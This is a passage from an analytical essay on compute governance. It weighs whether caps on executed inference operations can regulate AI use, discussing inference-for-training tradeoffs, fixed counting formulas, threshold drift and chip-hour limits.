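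Whether tenfold slack is acceptable depends on how much training the extra inference can replace. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that 100 to 1,000 times more inference usually replaces about 100 times as much training. At that rate, ten times more inference replaces roughly 5 to 10 times as much training. That is a lot for a cap meant to separate one generation of models from the next, but little for a cap far above ordinary use. For example, a limit of 10²⁰ FLOPs would allow 1,400 runs of the example task without caching or 18,000 with it, so it would affect only very large projects on either server.

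Another reply is that a standard can fix the formula. The count then stays the same when the serving stack changes, as the identical entries in the reference-count rows show. Aun and colleagues propose a fixed unit based on one token from a particular Llama model, with a published formula for each model and a stated margin of error. Their records keep the underlying token counts, so if the formula changes, an auditor can recalculate old bills exactly. A law could require the same records, and checking them need not take much computation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates that rerunning a random sample of batches would take between 0.001 and 0.16 percent of the daily computation at the scale of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

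Even with a fixed formula, someone has to choose which tokens to count, and that choice changed the total more than 80-fold in the coding logs. Developers could also change the model in ways the formula misses. The 2N formula counts each parameter once per token, so a model that ran every token through the same layers ten times would do about ten times the arithmetic counted. A distilled student would count as a small model however much computing its teacher had used. For training thresholds, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest allowing for savings of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses another model. A similar correction for inference would be crude, but it wouldn't require anyone to trace the origin of every answer.

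Margins and revisions could also compensate for drift. At the threefold yearly decline estimated earlier, a tenfold margin would last about two years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that regulators should be able to change thresholds quickly, and notes that the European Commission can do so without full parliamentary approval. Yet the EU's training threshold, which dates from June 2024, was unchanged in July 2026. If the training compute needed for a given capability also fell threefold a year, it would have dropped about ninefold over those two years.

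Revising a cap on executed operations would also hurt operators with older software. If a regulator lowered the cap from 6.9 × 10¹⁶ to 5.5 × 10¹⁵ because caching had become standard, an agent without caching would have to stop during its fourth call. Ord suggests a way to update training thresholds without counting inference. The law would cover every model above 10²⁶ training FLOPs, plus models above a lower figure, such as 10²⁴, if their developers trained them to benefit from large amounts of inference.

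Finally, a cap on executed operations still limits the hardware an operator can keep busy with arithmetic, and no serving software can get around this for work that the count includes. By the earlier figures for an H100, 10¹⁶ FLOPs would take 10 seconds at full rated speed, but 50 minutes when decoding for a single user, because the chip waits on memory. The cap therefore limits time on the chip only loosely.

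A limit on chip-hours would be easier to check, since it doesn't depend on what the software does. One H100 can perform at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit FLOPs in an hour, enough for 51 runs of the example task without caching or 652 with it. The limit would also cover advance thinking, rejected guesses and prepared answers that nobody requested, without assigning them to anyone. But it would apply to a company or a data centre, and it couldn't distinguish a dangerous task from harmless ones on the same chips.
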